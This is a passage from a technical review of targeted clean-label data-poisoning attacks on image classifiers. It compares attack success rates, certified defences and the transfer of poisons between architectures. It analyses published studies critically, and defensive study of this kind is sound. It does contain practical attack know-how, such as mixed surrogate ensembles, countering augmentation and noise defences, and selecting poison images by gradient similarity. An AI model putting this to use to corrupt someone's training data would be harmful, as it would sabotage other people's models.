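That explanation is plausible but untested, and other things changed along with the data set. The victims were VGG-16 networks instead of ResNet-18s, the poisoning budget was 0.05%, and EPA came from 8 clean networks instead of 100. A network's predictions at successive epochs are far from independent, so an average over 8 networks is a noisy estimate. Calculating EPA on TinyImageNet with 100 networks would show whether the measure fails there or the estimate was too rough.

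### Other possible predictors

EPA resembles several older measures of how hard an image is to learn. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes two of them. The consistency score measures how often networks label an image correctly at the end of training, over many retrainings. Cumulative binary training loss counts the correct labels over the epochs of a single run. EPA averages over both retrainings and epochs.

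The survey treats these scores as stand-ins for memorisation, where a network labels a training image correctly only because that image was in its training set. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) notes that an image's consistency score is typically one minus its estimated memorisation. Memorisation can't predict a target's vulnerability, because the target is not in the training set. The remaining possible predictor is how often networks label an image correctly without having trained on it, which for a test image is close to what EPA already measures.

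The variance of gradients, a more distinct alternative, measures how much an image's gradients change during training. In a simple two-dimensional example, *Estimating Example Difficulty Using Variance of Gradients* (2020) found the highest scores for the points closest to the decision boundary. Xu and colleagues mention this measure as a possible replacement for EPA but have not tested it.

Other researchers have measured directly how much the training data has to change before a prediction changes:

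- *Datamodels* (2022) reports that for more than a quarter of 300 CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 100 of the 50,000 training images was enough to flip the prediction.
- Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, studied simple text classifiers. They found that the number of removals correlates with the classifier's predicted probability but adds information to it.
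- *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) changed labels instead of removing examples. Relabelling less than 2% of the training data could usually flip a prediction, including some that the classifier had made with confidence.

The last two results agree with the finding that confidence predicts vulnerability poorly. These counts seem closer to poisoning than EPA is, because they measure sensitivity to the training data and not just difficulty. However, an attacker who may only alter pixels slightly cannot remove or relabel images. Nobody appears to have checked whether the images whose predictions flip most easily are also the easiest to poison.

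The results on EPA, δ and τ also seem to lack independent replication. They all come from one research group, which presented the first version at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025.

The most serious challenge to EPA comes from work on linear classifiers, a simpler setting, in which Rose and colleagues tried to get whole groups of similar data points misclassified. They measured a group's difficulty by the number of poisons needed to make the classifier mislabel half of it, and excluded groups that the clean classifier already got wrong. This left 12,317 groups in artificial data and 2,736 in census data.

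Neither the clean classifier's accuracy on a group nor its loss on that group correlated significantly with the difficulty of the attack. In one artificial data set, two groups were similar in size and roughly the same distance from the decision boundary, and the clean classifier got every point in both right, yet one group took twice as many poisons to attack as the other.

Rose and colleagues found one measure that correlated strongly with how hard a group is to attack. They looked for a classifier that mislabels the group while fitting the rest of the training data as well as possible, and measured how much worse it fitted the clean data than the original classifier did. If the difference is small, the attacker can move the decision boundary past the group without disturbing other points. The attack is harder when the group is surrounded by points that the classifier has to get right,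 because moving the boundary affects them too.

EPA and δ describe only the target and leave out this resistance, and τ captures it in only one direction, the pull of the clean data on the overall size of the weights. The result may not hold for single images and deep networks, especially since the attackers in these experiments added new points instead of slightly altering correctly labelled ones. But testing the idea on CIFAR-10 would take little extra work, because the δ step already produces weights that mislabel the target. An experimenter would only need to measure how much the clean training loss rises when a network moves to those weights, and compare that rise with the success rates of the 9,000 attacks.

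## Does resistance come from the image, the training data or the learner?

Rose and colleagues' results suggest that a target can resist poisoning because the data around it keep the decision boundary from moving. Theorists have asked more generally how many poisons one image can withstand, whatever the defender does. Their answers depend on the image, the training data and the learner, which is the whole procedure, including the architecture, that turns a data set into a classifier.

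### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) links an image's resistance to how much clean data it takes to learn that image. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner labels the image correctly with a fixed probability, such as 90%. The paper conjectures that an attacker can reduce any learner's accuracy on the image to the level of guessing by changing about N/n examples in any training set of N. The intuition is that n examples drawn at random from the poisoned set would include about one poisoned example.

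This attacker is much stronger than a clean-label one because it knows the distribution of the clean data, can add examples with any label and can remove others. A clean-label attacker might therefore need far more than N/n poisons. But n refers to the most data-efficient learner possible, and an ordinary network may fail with far fewer than N/n. The conjecture sets an upper limit on resistance and does not predict how often gradient matching will succeed.

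Wang and colleagues prove it for data in which each of k classes forms a round Gaussian cloud around an unknown centre. Let g be how much further the target is from the second-nearest centre than from the nearest, in standard deviations. Let Δ measure how little two clouds overlap if their centres are g apart:

Δ = probability that a standard normal variable lies between −g/2 and g/2

(The printed formula omits the division by 2, although the lemma behind it includes it.) Learning the target's label takes at least about k/Δ clean examples, and changing a share of about Δ/k of the training set defeats any learner that the proof covers. For ten classes and 50,000 examples, leaving out constant factors:

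| g | Δ | Clean examples needed, k/Δ | Lethal dose, NΔ/k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.383 | 26 | 1,915 |
| 0.1 | 0.040 | 251 | 199 |

The second target is nearly halfway between two classes. It takes about ten times as much data to learn as the first and withstands about a tenth as many poisons. The attacker makes the training data look like a sample from a slightly different distribution, in which the other class is nearer to the target. A learner that handles that distribution correctly therefore misclassifies the target.

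The other two proofs concern even simpler tasks. In one, perfect features have already sorted the images into k clusters, and the learner only has to learn each cluster's label. In the other, the inputs have nothing in common, so the learner can only memorise them.

All three proofs exclude learners that ignore the data, such as a program that always answers "bird". In the Gaussian task, the learner must choose the correct label more often than chance wherever the centres lie, and must not favour any wrong label. In the other two tasks, swapping two labels in the training data must swap those labels in the learner's answers. A network trained from random weights should meet this condition, because its output units start interchangeable. But none of these tasks resembles CIFAR-10, and nobody appears to have proved the conjecture for convolutional networks on photographs.

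*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) proves a lower bound on the damage an attacker can do to any randomised learner by poisoning a fraction η of the training data, when η is below 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how many examples a family of classifiers can fit with arbitrary labels. The proof combines d separate small problems and puts all the poisons into the one that contains the target, which raises the poisoned fraction there to dη. The bound holds for some worst-case distribution, so it can't be used to rank the images in a given data set by how well they resist poisoning.

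### Certificates for single images

A certificate is a proof that no attack below a certain size can change the predicted label of a particular image. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) introduced a way to get one against an attacker who may insert or delete any training examples. The defender divides the training set into k parts using a hash function, which computes a number from each example. The defender then trains one network on each part, and the networks vote on the test image's label.

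Each insertion or deletion affects only one part, so it changes at most one vote. Suppose 50 networks classify an image of a bird, with 30 voting "bird" and 12 voting "dog". The attacker gains most by turning "bird" votes into "dog" votes, because each switch narrows the gap of 18 by two. Nine switches produce a tie. If ties go to the class listed first, and "bird" is listed before "dog", the prediction is still "bird" and the certificate is 9. With 20 votes for "bird" and 17 for "dog", the certificate would be only 1.

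The certificates differ because some images are easy to recognise after training on 1,000 examples, a fiftieth of CIFAR-10, and others are not. If p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the top two classes and each part holds n examples, the certificate is roughly

(p₁ − p₂) · N / (2n)

For the first bird, the formula gives 0.36 × 50,000 / 2,000 = 9. The formula and the conjecture both contain the ratio N/n, so if the conjecture is true and the networks learn from as few examples as possible, voting gets within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

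The original method certified at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images against nine insertions or deletions. Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023), in *Run-Off Election*, added a second round in which every network chooses between the two leading classes, so that votes for other classes are not wasted. They also trained several networks on each part and averaged their outputs. With 50 parts, they could certify these shares of the test images as correctly classified:

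| Insertions and deletions | 16 networks per part | 32 networks per part |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.9% | 66.0% |
| 10 | 52.7% | 61.5% |
| 15 | 41.5% | 56.1% |
| 20 | 27.5% | 47.6% |

The big gain from 32 networks is surprising because the same doubling made almost no difference on a set of traffic signs, so the middle column is safer to rely on.

No image here can have a certificate above 25, because that is half of the 50 votes. Splitting the training data into more parts raises this limit but leaves each network with less data. With 250 parts and 16 networks per part, Rezaei and colleagues certified 15% of images against 60 changes, but only 47% against ten.

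These numbers are tiny compared with the size of the attacks. Altering an existing image counts as one deletion and one insertion, so the usual 1% budget of 500 altered images amounts to 1,000 changes. The certificates also apply to the voting ensemble, not to a single ResNet-18. An image without a certificate may still be very hard to poison, because the proof assumes that a single poison always flips a network's vote.

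Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, drop that assumption for attackers who can only change labels. They calculate how many label changes it takes to flip each network's prediction, then the fewest needed to flip the vote. With the training data split into ten parts, they certified half of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images against 219 label changes, compared with 173 when they used 1,000 parts. For a single network trained on all the data, they could still certify some images against 1,000 changes. These networks are idealised as infinitely wide and take features from an existing network as input. For attackers who can also alter the images, they still regard voting over separate parts as the state of the art.

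*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) offers a guarantee closer to clean-label poisoning, bounding how much limited pixel changes can affect training itself. In a test where the victim fine-tuned a pretrained network on medical images, the guaranteed accuracy fell below the network's accuracy before fine-tuning once the attacker could alter about 500 of the 6,000 images in a batch by more than 0.02.

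### How the learner changes the dose

Wang and colleagues tested the role of the learner by training the voting networks with stronger random image alterations. On CIFAR-10, the networks then needed half as much data for the same accuracy. The defender could therefore split the data into more parts, and the ensemble tolerated about twice as many poisons at a similar certified accuracy. On traffic signs, it tolerated more than three times as many. The test images and the original training data were the same, so this gain came entirely from the learner.

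Pretraining can have a larger effect. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) reports a certified accuracy of 96% against three poisons on a task with five classes and ten training images per class. Three poisons is a large number for such a small training set, but the guarantee covers only that set, not the pretraining data.

The calculations of Mohgaonkar and colleagues show in detail how image, data and learner combine. For two classes and a very wide, strongly regularised network, the score of a target t is

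score(t) = Σᵢ yᵢ Q(t, i)

where yᵢ is +1 or −1, depending on the label of training image i, and Q(t, i) measures how similar the network treats the two images as being. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. The attacker's best strategy is to flip the labels that contribute most to the correct answer.

Suppose two targets both have a score of 100. If the largest contributions to the first are 5 each, every flip lowers its score by 10, and 11 flips change its label. If the largest contributions to the second are 1 each, changing its label takes 51 flips. The second target is safer because its label depends on many training images instead of a few. Q depends on the architecture, so another network could spread the contributions differently and make the first target safer than the second.

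### What surrounds the target

Rose and colleagues varied the training data by generating two-dimensional data sets whose classes were separated to different degrees. They then attacked groups of neighbouring points, with a linear classifier as the victim. In a poorly separated set, even the hardest group in their illustration needed poisons amounting to only 3.5% of the training set. In a well-separated set, the groups needed between 5% and 36%. The CIFAR-10 results of Xu and colleagues fit this pattern. Cats and dogs, which are hard to classify, were almost uniformly easy targets, while airplanes varied widely in how hard they were to attack.

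In the census data, where the classifier predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, Rose and colleagues attacked groups of low earners with shared characteristics. Among groups of similar size that the clean classifier got entirely right, a group was easier to attack if a larger share of the people with its characteristics were high earners, because high earners already had the label the attacker wanted. Difficulty still varied widely among groups where that share was 20–30%. Two groups of women in clerical jobs differed only in family status, but attacking one took poisons amounting to 7% of the training set and attacking the other took 2%.

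Measured resistance also depends on the attacker's skill. Attacking one artificial group took 87 poisons when the attacker steered training towards a well-chosen classifier and 647 when the classifier was poorly chosen, with the same clean data. Some differences in measured resistance between targets may therefore shrink as attacks improve.

### Are the same images hard for every network?

Nearly all the evidence on hard and easy CIFAR-10 images comes from ResNet-18. In their 2026 revision, Xu and colleagues added a small test on VGG-13, with two poison classes and a 1% budget. They grouped the targets by EPA, which measures how often clean networks classify a target correctly during training.

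| Targets | Gradient matching, two poison classes | Bullseye Polytope, two poison classes |
|---|---|---|
| High EPA | 9%, 22% | 0%, 0% |
| Middle EPA | 97%, 78% | 3%, 0% |
| Low EPA | 100%, 100% | 69%, 66% |

Every rate in this test is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests four images per group and eight victims per image. If so, we can work out the result for each image from the published averages and standard deviations. In the group that averaged 22%, the attack must have succeeded on 5, 2, 0 and 0 of the eight victims for the four images. In the middle group, which averaged 78%, it succeeded on all eight victims for three images and on one victim for the fourth.

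The high and low groups do not overlap for gradient matching. With four images in each group, a complete separation in this direction would happen by chance once in 70 tries. EPA therefore probably works on VGG-13 too, although four images per group are too few to show how well. The result also makes the VGG design a less likely explanation for EPA's failure on TinyImageNet, where the victims were VGG-16 networks.

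Xu and colleagues do not say whether they recalculated EPA with VGG-13 networks or reused the ranking from ResNet-18, or whether they attacked the same images on both. If they reused the ranking, images that ResNet-18 learns easily are also hard to poison on VGG-13, which would be direct evidence that resistance carries over between architectures. If they recalculated it, the hard images could differ between the two networks, and the test would show only that each network resists poisoning on the images it learns easily.

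A table of the success rate for each target on each architecture, measured over several victims, would settle this. Averages over targets can't replace it because they don't show which images resist. Suppose attacks on ResNet-18 succeed 90% of the time on image A and 10% on image B. If VGG-13 has the same 50% average, image B might be the hard one for both networks, or VGG-13's rates might be reversed.

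The experimenter would have to make the poisons for each column on that column's architecture. Otherwise, an image could look resistant only because the poisons failed to transfer. The poison class and the budget should stay the same across each row, and the budget should be low enough that attacks don't succeed on nearly every target. Recording EPA for each architecture would show whether resistance changes along with how easily the network learns the image.

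Random differences between victims also limit how closely two columns can agree. In the invented mix of targets used earlier, the true success rates had a variance of 0.087, and the mean of p(1 − p) was 0.078. If two architectures had identical true rates for every image, the expected correlation between their measured rates with eight victims per cell would be about

0.087 / (0.087 + 0.078/8) = 0.90

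With one victim per cell it would be only 0.53, and a reader could mistake perfect agreement for a strong effect of architecture.

Nobody appears to have published such a table. Comparisons of architectures usually average over the targets, and the VGG-13 test gives only group averages. A table covering 100 images and four architectures, with one poison class per image and eight victims per cell, would require 400 sets of poisons and 3,200 victims. That is less than 5% of the 72,000 victims that Xu and colleagues trained for their main experiment.

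## How much does success depend on the victim's architecture and training settings?

Without such a table, researchers can compare architectures only by average success rate. The averages below come from poisons made on the victim's own architecture.

### MetaPoison on three small networks

Huang and colleagues tested MetaPoison on ConvNetBN, VGG13 and ResNet20, using dog poisons against bird targets and frog poisons against airplane targets. At a 1% poison budget, success rates ranged from 40% to 90% depending on the network and the class pair, so architecture alone doesn't explain the 50-point spread.

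Each success rate comes from ten targets with six victims each. If those targets vary as much as the invented mix used earlier, the standard error is about 10 percentage points. Comparisons between networks may be more precise, because each network was tested on the same ten target birds. But this helps only if the birds that are hard to target on one network are also hard to target on another, which nobody has shown.

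On all three networks, success fell most sharply when the share of poisoned training images dropped from 1% to 0.1%. Some attacks still worked at 0.01%, or five images, and on ResNet20 a single altered dog image occasionally seemed to be enough. But unpoisoned networks also sometimes label a bird "dog", so a few successes with one poisoned image are weak evidence that the poison caused them.

### A shallow network and a deep one

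Geiping and colleagues compared four attacks on a plain ConvNet and a ResNet-18, both trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with a 1% budget. They used their own attack framework for the first three rows of the table, changing only the quantity the attacker minimises, and ran the original code for MetaPoison.

| Attack | ConvNet | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 78.75% | 3.75% |
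| Feature collision | 52.5% | 1.25% |
| MetaPoison | 35% | 42.5% |

The two networks are about equally vulnerable to gradient matching, but the ConvNet is twenty times as vulnerable to Bullseye Polytope as the other network. How vulnerable a network is therefore depends on the attack.

The columns also differ in more than architecture. In the first three rows, the perturbation bound was 32 on the ConvNet but 16 on ResNet-18, and the ConvNet's learning rate was a tenth of ResNet-18's. Gradient matching did no better on the ConvNet despite the looser bound, so the ConvNet might be harder to attack if the bounds were equal.

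MetaPoison is the only attack in the table with the same bound on both networks. Its bound on the ConvNet is also 16 because it did worse there at 32. Its success rates on the two networks differ by 7.5 points, with standard errors of 11 and 8 points, so they show no clear difference between the networks.

The looser bound probably helped Bullseye Polytope and feature collision on the ConvNet, but seems unlikely to explain a 75-point gap. Running both attacks on ResNet-18 at a bound of 32 would show how much of the gap remains.

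### Why attacks on features fail from scratch

Feature collision and Bullseye Polytope both tune the poison's pixels to one network's features. Suppose the attacker adds a small change Δ to a dog image b. In a newly trained victim with features f′, the poison's features are roughly

f′(b + Δ) ≈ f′(b) + J′Δ

where the matrix J′ describes how the victim's features respond to each pixel. The attacker chose Δ to produce a large, precise shift in the surrogate, whose matrix J is different. In the victim, the same Δ produces a shift in some other direction, and the poison keeps the features of an ordinary dog.

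Even if a poison starts near the bird in the victim's feature space, it may move away during training, as happened when Shafahi and colleagues let the victim retrain every layer. Gradient matching could in principle have the same problem, because it also tunes the poison to one set of weights. But it is designed to influence the updates to every layer, which matters when the victim is training all of them.

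The ConvNet may be an exception because it is shallow. Its features are closer to simple edges and colours, which separately trained networks tend to learn in similar forms, so more of the intended shift could carry over from one network to another. Geiping and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the ConvNet also lacks ResNet-18's batch normalisation and skip connections.

Xu and colleagues' results on VGG-13, a deep network without skip connections, suggest that skip connections are not the main reason. On CIFAR-10 images that clean networks classified with moderate reliability, Bullseye Polytope almost always failed against VGG-13, while gradient matching usually succeeded.

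Depth can't be the whole explanation either. On TinyImageNet, with VGG-16 victims trained from scratch, gradient matching did only slightly better than Bullseye Polytope, succeeding 67% of the time compared with 62%, averaged over the groups of targets that Xu and colleagues tested. The networks are similar in design, so the data set probably accounts for much of the change. With 200 classes and only 500 training images in each, a smaller shift may be enough to make the network mislabel a target.

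### Wider networks and ImageNet

Geiping and colleagues changed the width of ResNet-18, meaning the number of filters in each layer, while keeping its depth. They tested two versions of the attack. The version that matches both the length and direction of the gradients works best on very narrow networks and didn't improve as the network got wider. The version that matches only the direction worked better on wider networks, and they suggest that it exploits their greater capacity. An experimenter who tested only one version could reach the wrong conclusion about whether wide networks are easier to poison.

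On ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues report that gradient matching worked on ResNet-18 and, at a budget of 0.1%, on ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2. With ten victims per network, a success rate of 80% has a standard error of about 13 points. The results are enough to show that the attack works on more than one architecture, but too imprecise to rank the architectures.

Geiping and colleagues used publicly available models as their ImageNet surrogates but trained the victims themselves with their own schedule, so the attacker didn't need to copy the victim's exact training settings. The surrogate's training can still matter. On CIFAR-10, training the surrogate for only 20 epochs could be enough at ε = 16, but at ε = 8 longer training made the poisons stronger.

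### Random crops and flips

Random crops and flips, known as data augmentation, affected gradient matching more than the change from ConvNet to ResNet-18 did. Augmentation protects the network only against an attacker who hasn't prepared for it. On ResNet-18, it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5%, but the rate rose back to 91.25% when the attacker prepared for it.

Huang and colleagues got a different result with MetaPoison. They made poisons on ConvNetBN with a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 125 images, no augmentation and no regularisation (penalties that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely). They then changed the victims' settings and trained 30 victims for each of ten birds. Augmentation and large changes in the learning rate or batch size lowered success only modestly. This surprised them, because they had thought that crops and flips might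 cancel the poisons' effect.

One possible reason is that MetaPoison uses 24 surrogates, whereas the fragile version of gradient matching used one. When Geiping and colleagues used eight surrogates without preparing for augmentation, the attack succeeded 78.75% of the time. They list the victims in that test as trained without crops and flips, but this is probably a misprint, since a single surrogate reached 100% on such victims. If the victims did use augmentation, the seven extra surrogates recovered most of the success lost to it.

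MetaPoison's colour shifts may also help its poisons survive augmentation, because cropping or flipping an image leaves its colours unchanged. An experiment could separate this effect from that of using multiple surrogates by making the poisons with a single surrogate, or without colour shifts, and training victims on them with and without augmentation.

### Optimisers and noise

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested how the way the original network was trained affects attacks on fine-tuned victims. They compared two optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies the same learning rate to every weight, while Adam adjusts the step for each weight separately.

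| Training before the attack | Feature collision | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, no augmentation | 92% | 88% |
| Adam, with augmentation | 42% | 37% |
| SGD, with augmentation | 51% | 12% |

Augmentation roughly halved the success of both attacks. Schwarzschild and colleagues also conclude that SGD makes networks significantly harder to poison, but their numbers support this only for Convex Polytope. (Their main text gives 19% for that attack with SGD, not 12%.) Feature collision did 9 points better with SGD than with Adam, a difference small enough to be chance.

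The better-trained networks were also more accurate. The network used for feature collision classified 74% of test images correctly without augmentation, 82% with augmentation and Adam, and 86% with augmentation and SGD. Images that networks classify reliably tend to resist poisoning, so some of the protection may come from higher accuracy rather than from the crops and flips themselves, but the experiments don't separate the two effects.

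Geiping and colleagues tested gradient matching against differentially private training, which limits the size of each gradient and adds random noise to it so that no single image has much influence. On ResNet-18, the attack's success rate fell below 15% only when the noise was strong enough to lower validation accuracy by more than 20 points. They also found that an attacker who knows the noise level can counter this effectively by adding the same noise while making the poisons.

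### The 2021 benchmark

Schwarzschild and colleagues built a common benchmark because the original tests of these attacks differed too much for their success rates to be compared. Some used networks that a real victim would be unlikely to choose. Feature collision, for example, succeeded 92% of the time on a small variant of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, but only 4% of the time when the researchers substituted ResNet-18. Both victims were fine-tuned, so feature collision can fail even when the victim is not trained from scratch.

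The size of the training set could reverse the ranking of two attacks. Schwarzschild and colleagues held the budget at 1% and increased the number of images:

| Poisons | Training images | Feature collision | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 46% | 100% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 63% | 88% |
| 200 | 20,000 | 76% | 76% |
| 500 | 50,000 | 78% | 26% |

Each attack ran in its original set-up here, with a different network. The ranking also reversed when the researchers gave both attacks the same set-up. Convex Polytope succeeded more often with five poisons (19% versus 2%), and feature collision succeeded more often with 500 (18% versus 4%).

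The benchmark fixes these choices. Every attack gets the same randomly drawn targets and base images, a perturbation bound of 8, and victims trained with SGD and augmentation. There are two kinds of task:

- In the transfer-learning task, the victim freezes a pretrained network and trains a new last layer. On CIFAR-10, the pretrained network comes from CIFAR-100, and 25 of the 2,500 new training images are poisons.
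- In the from-scratch task, the victim trains every layer from random weights on a full data set, with 500 poisons on CIFAR-10 or 250 on TinyImageNet.

Schwarzschild and colleagues consider 25 poisons a generous number because that is a tenth of one class. When they searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class, the largest single source supplied only 5 to 14 of the first 100 results.

These are the results when the attacker had the victim's architecture. Each comes from 100 trials, except for the last column, which has 25.

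| Attack | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, last layer only | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, from scratch | VGG16, TinyImageNet, last layer only | VGG16, TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 0% | 49% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 3% | 100% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | Not tested | 45% | Not tested | 32% |

(A second table in the same paper gives lower rates for the first column: 16% for feature collision and 24% for Convex Polytope.)

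Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that many of the published attacks are not a practical threat, but that some recent ones are a cause for concern. The low scores in the last-layer tasks are stronger evidence against feature collision and Convex Polytope than the scores of 0–4% from scratch, because both attacks were designed for pretrained victims and the last-layer tasks resemble those conditions.

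Bullseye Polytope's 44% success rate on VGG16 agrees with the later TinyImageNet results of Xu and colleagues. With 25 trials each, its 12-point difference from gradient matching has a standard error of about 14 points, so the result doesn't show that Bullseye Polytope is better on VGG16. The benchmark doesn't include MetaPoison.

The benchmark's 45% for gradient matching on ResNet-18 is half of the 90% that Geiping and colleagues measured with the same architecture, data set and budget. The benchmark halved the perturbation bound to 8, trained victims for 200 epochs instead of 40, and used 100 targets instead of ten. Xu and colleagues measured 79% on airplanes in 2025 experiments that also used 40 epochs. Published success rates for gradient matching on ResNet-18 can therefore vary as much as the MetaPoison rates did across three architectures and two class pairs.

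### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and uses a mechanism called attention to set how much information each patch takes from the others. It has largely the same layers as a language model and almost none of the convolutions in the other victims. In an undergraduate thesis, *Vision Transformers Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peery (2023) tested gradient matching on DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer. The victims started from public weights, and training could change every layer.

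The attack failed when Peery used the heavy augmentation recommended for this network, with a budget of 0.1% on CIFAR-100. This augmentation includes Mixup, which blends two training images and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. The attack succeeded on all eight victims in a test on CIFAR-10 that used only crops and flips and a budget of 1%. Both tests allowed a large perturbation of ε = 32, and the second used a single target, a dog that the attacker wanted labelled "frog".

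The budget and the data set changed along with the augmentation, so Peery ran a further test on CIFAR-10 with the budget held at 0.1%. Ordinary gradient matching failed even without Mixup and CutMix. The small budget may therefore have caused the earlier failure.

A stronger attack gives better evidence that the heavy augmentation protects the victim. In this attack, Peery chose the images to alter by the similarity of their gradients instead of at random. It succeeded on all three victims trained without Mixup and CutMix, but on neither of the two trained with them. Peery recommends both augmentations as a defence, but this result comes from five networks and one target. Peery also trained the surrogate with the same augmentation as the victim, but does not report an attack that optimises the poisons through the blending itself.

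Peery also suggests that vision transformers are naturally more robust than convolutional networks. The tests can't establish this, because they didn't include a convolutional network fine-tuned on the same data with the same targets.

The choice of target and poisons also mattered. In another group of tests, Peery attacked four targets and trained three victims for each, with ε = 16 and changes allowed in only 12 of each poison image's 16 patches. With randomly chosen poison images, the attack succeeded on six of the twelve victims, ranging from none of the three for one target to all three for another. When Peery chose the poison images by gradient similarity, the attack succeeded on all twelve.

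*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) reports that poisoning can also lower the overall accuracy of vision transformers. Nobody appears to have published a larger test of targeted attacks on vision transformers, or one that trains the transformers from scratch. Xu and colleagues still used ResNet and VGG networks in their 2025 and 2026 experiments.

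## Do poisons made on one architecture work on another?

An attacker who posts poisoned images on the web for scrapers to collect usually doesn't know which network will train on them, so the poisons may have to work on an architecture that wasn't used to make them. Measured success rates for such transfers range from a few per cent to more than 90%. Even for poisons made on a ResNet and used against a VGG network, the rates range from less than 10% to more than 80%.

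A low attack success rate on a victim network whose architecture differs from the surrogate's can mean that the poisons work only on the surrogate's architecture, or that the victim is hard to poison with any images.

### MetaPoison between small networks

Huang and colleagues made MetaPoison images on ConvNetBN, VGG13 and ResNet20, then used them to train victim networks with the other architectures from scratch. The attack altered dog images amounting to 1% of CIFAR-10 and targeted ten bird images. It was not adapted to the change of architecture, since all the surrogates for a given set of poisons had the same one.

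Poisons made on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on the other two networks. With the same classes and budget, they succeeded 72% of the time on ResNet20 itself, so the attacker lost little or nothing by guessing the wrong architecture.

Poisons made on VGG13 did much worse on ResNet20 than poisons made on ResNet20 did on VGG13. Transfer therefore can't depend only on how similar two networks are, because similarity is the same in both directions. Huang and colleagues suspect that VGG13 produces weaker poisons because it lacks batch normalisation. They advise attackers to make poisons on the strongest architecture available, which here was ResNet20.

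### Gradient matching on the common benchmark

Geiping and colleagues got a very different result when they tested gradient matching on Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark. The budget was again 1% of CIFAR-10 and the perturbation bound was 8. Each success rate in the table comes from 100 trials.

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victims | MobileNetV2 victims | VGG11 victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
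| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two ResNet-18s, two MobileNetV2s, two VGG11s | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Poisons made on one ResNet-18 worked nearly as well on MobileNetV2 as on ResNet-18. The 9-point difference is about 1.3 standard errors, so there may be no real loss. The attack mostly failed on VGG11, where the 37-point drop is far too large to be chance.

The 8% success rate probably still reflects some effect from the poisons. Without poisoning, a network that gets one test image in ten wrong, with its mistakes spread evenly over nine wrong labels, would give a random target the wanted label about 1% of the time. Convex Polytope scored 1% on VGG11 in the same benchmark.

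Aghakhani and colleagues quote a figure of 26% for gradient matching on this benchmark from an independent test, presumably averaged over the three victim architectures. This roughly agrees with the first row of the table, which averages 29.67%.

### Mixed sets of surrogates

Using four ResNet-18 surrogates instead of one may have helped on ResNet-18 victims, but the 10-point gain could be due to chance. It did not help on VGG11. Replacing the four with a mixed set of six surrogates raised the success rate on VGG11 from 7% to 35%, a difference of more than five standard errors.

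When the attacker prepares for VGG11, the same kind of attack succeeds on it at least a third of the time, so the 8% is not due to VGG11 being immune to gradient matching at this bound. The ResNet-18 poisons failed mainly because they did not transfer.

The mixed set also did not measurably reduce the attack's success on the other victims. Its success rate on ResNet-18 was between the rates for one and four ResNet-18 surrogates, and its rate on MobileNetV2 was the highest of the three. Training six networks takes longer than training one, but the extra time is small on CIFAR-10.

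Two of the six surrogates were VGG11s, the same architecture as the victim, so the 35% success rate doesn't measure transfer to an architecture that the attacker left out. A test of that would use only ResNet-18s and MobileNetV2s as surrogates. If the rate stayed near 8%, mixing architectures would help an attacker only when the set includes the victim's architecture. The benchmark test also had no set made only of VGG11s, so it is unclear whether 35% is close to the most that gradient matching can achieve there.

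### Transfer on ImageNet

Geiping and colleagues also made poisons on several common ImageNet networks, tested each set on the others, and found that poisons made on one architecture can produce the attacker's chosen label on another. The attacker used a single architecture for each set and knew nothing about the victim. The budget was 0.1%, and the perturbation bound was 16, twice the bound in the CIFAR-10 benchmark.

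Each rate averages ten runs, so it has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. Ten runs are enough to show that transfer happens on ImageNet, but not to show reliably which pairs of networks allow it or to detect a drop like the one from 45% to 36% on CIFAR-10.

A black-box attacker may not have the victim's training data either. In a separate ImageNet test using the same architecture for both networks, Geiping and colleagues trained the surrogate on a random half of the data and the victim on another random half, which would also have removed about half of the poisons. The attack succeeded in four of five runs. When each network had only 30% of the data, it succeeded in three of five. Five runs are very few, but they show that gradient matching doesn't require the two networks to train on the same images.

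### A third attack on the same three networks

In 2021, Zheng and Li, in *First-Order Efficient General-Purpose Clean-Label Data Poisoning*, tested transfer between ConvNetBN, VGG-13 and ResNet-20, the networks that Huang and colleagues had used. Their attack, called the first-order attack here, starts from a surrogate's weights θ and works out a small step that would push the surrogate towards the wrong label for the target:

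δ = −α∇A(θ)

Here A is the adversarial loss and α is a small positive number. The attacker then changes the poisons so that they fit the shifted weights θ + δ better than the current ones. If ℓ(p; θ) is the training loss of a poison p, its pixels move in the direction

∇ₚℓ(p; θ) − ∇ₚℓ(p; θ + δ)

A victim that trains on such images has a reason to move its weights from θ towards θ + δ.

This is closely related to gradient matching. When α is small, the difference above is approximately

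α · ∇ₚ[∇A(θ) · ∇ℓ(p; θ)]

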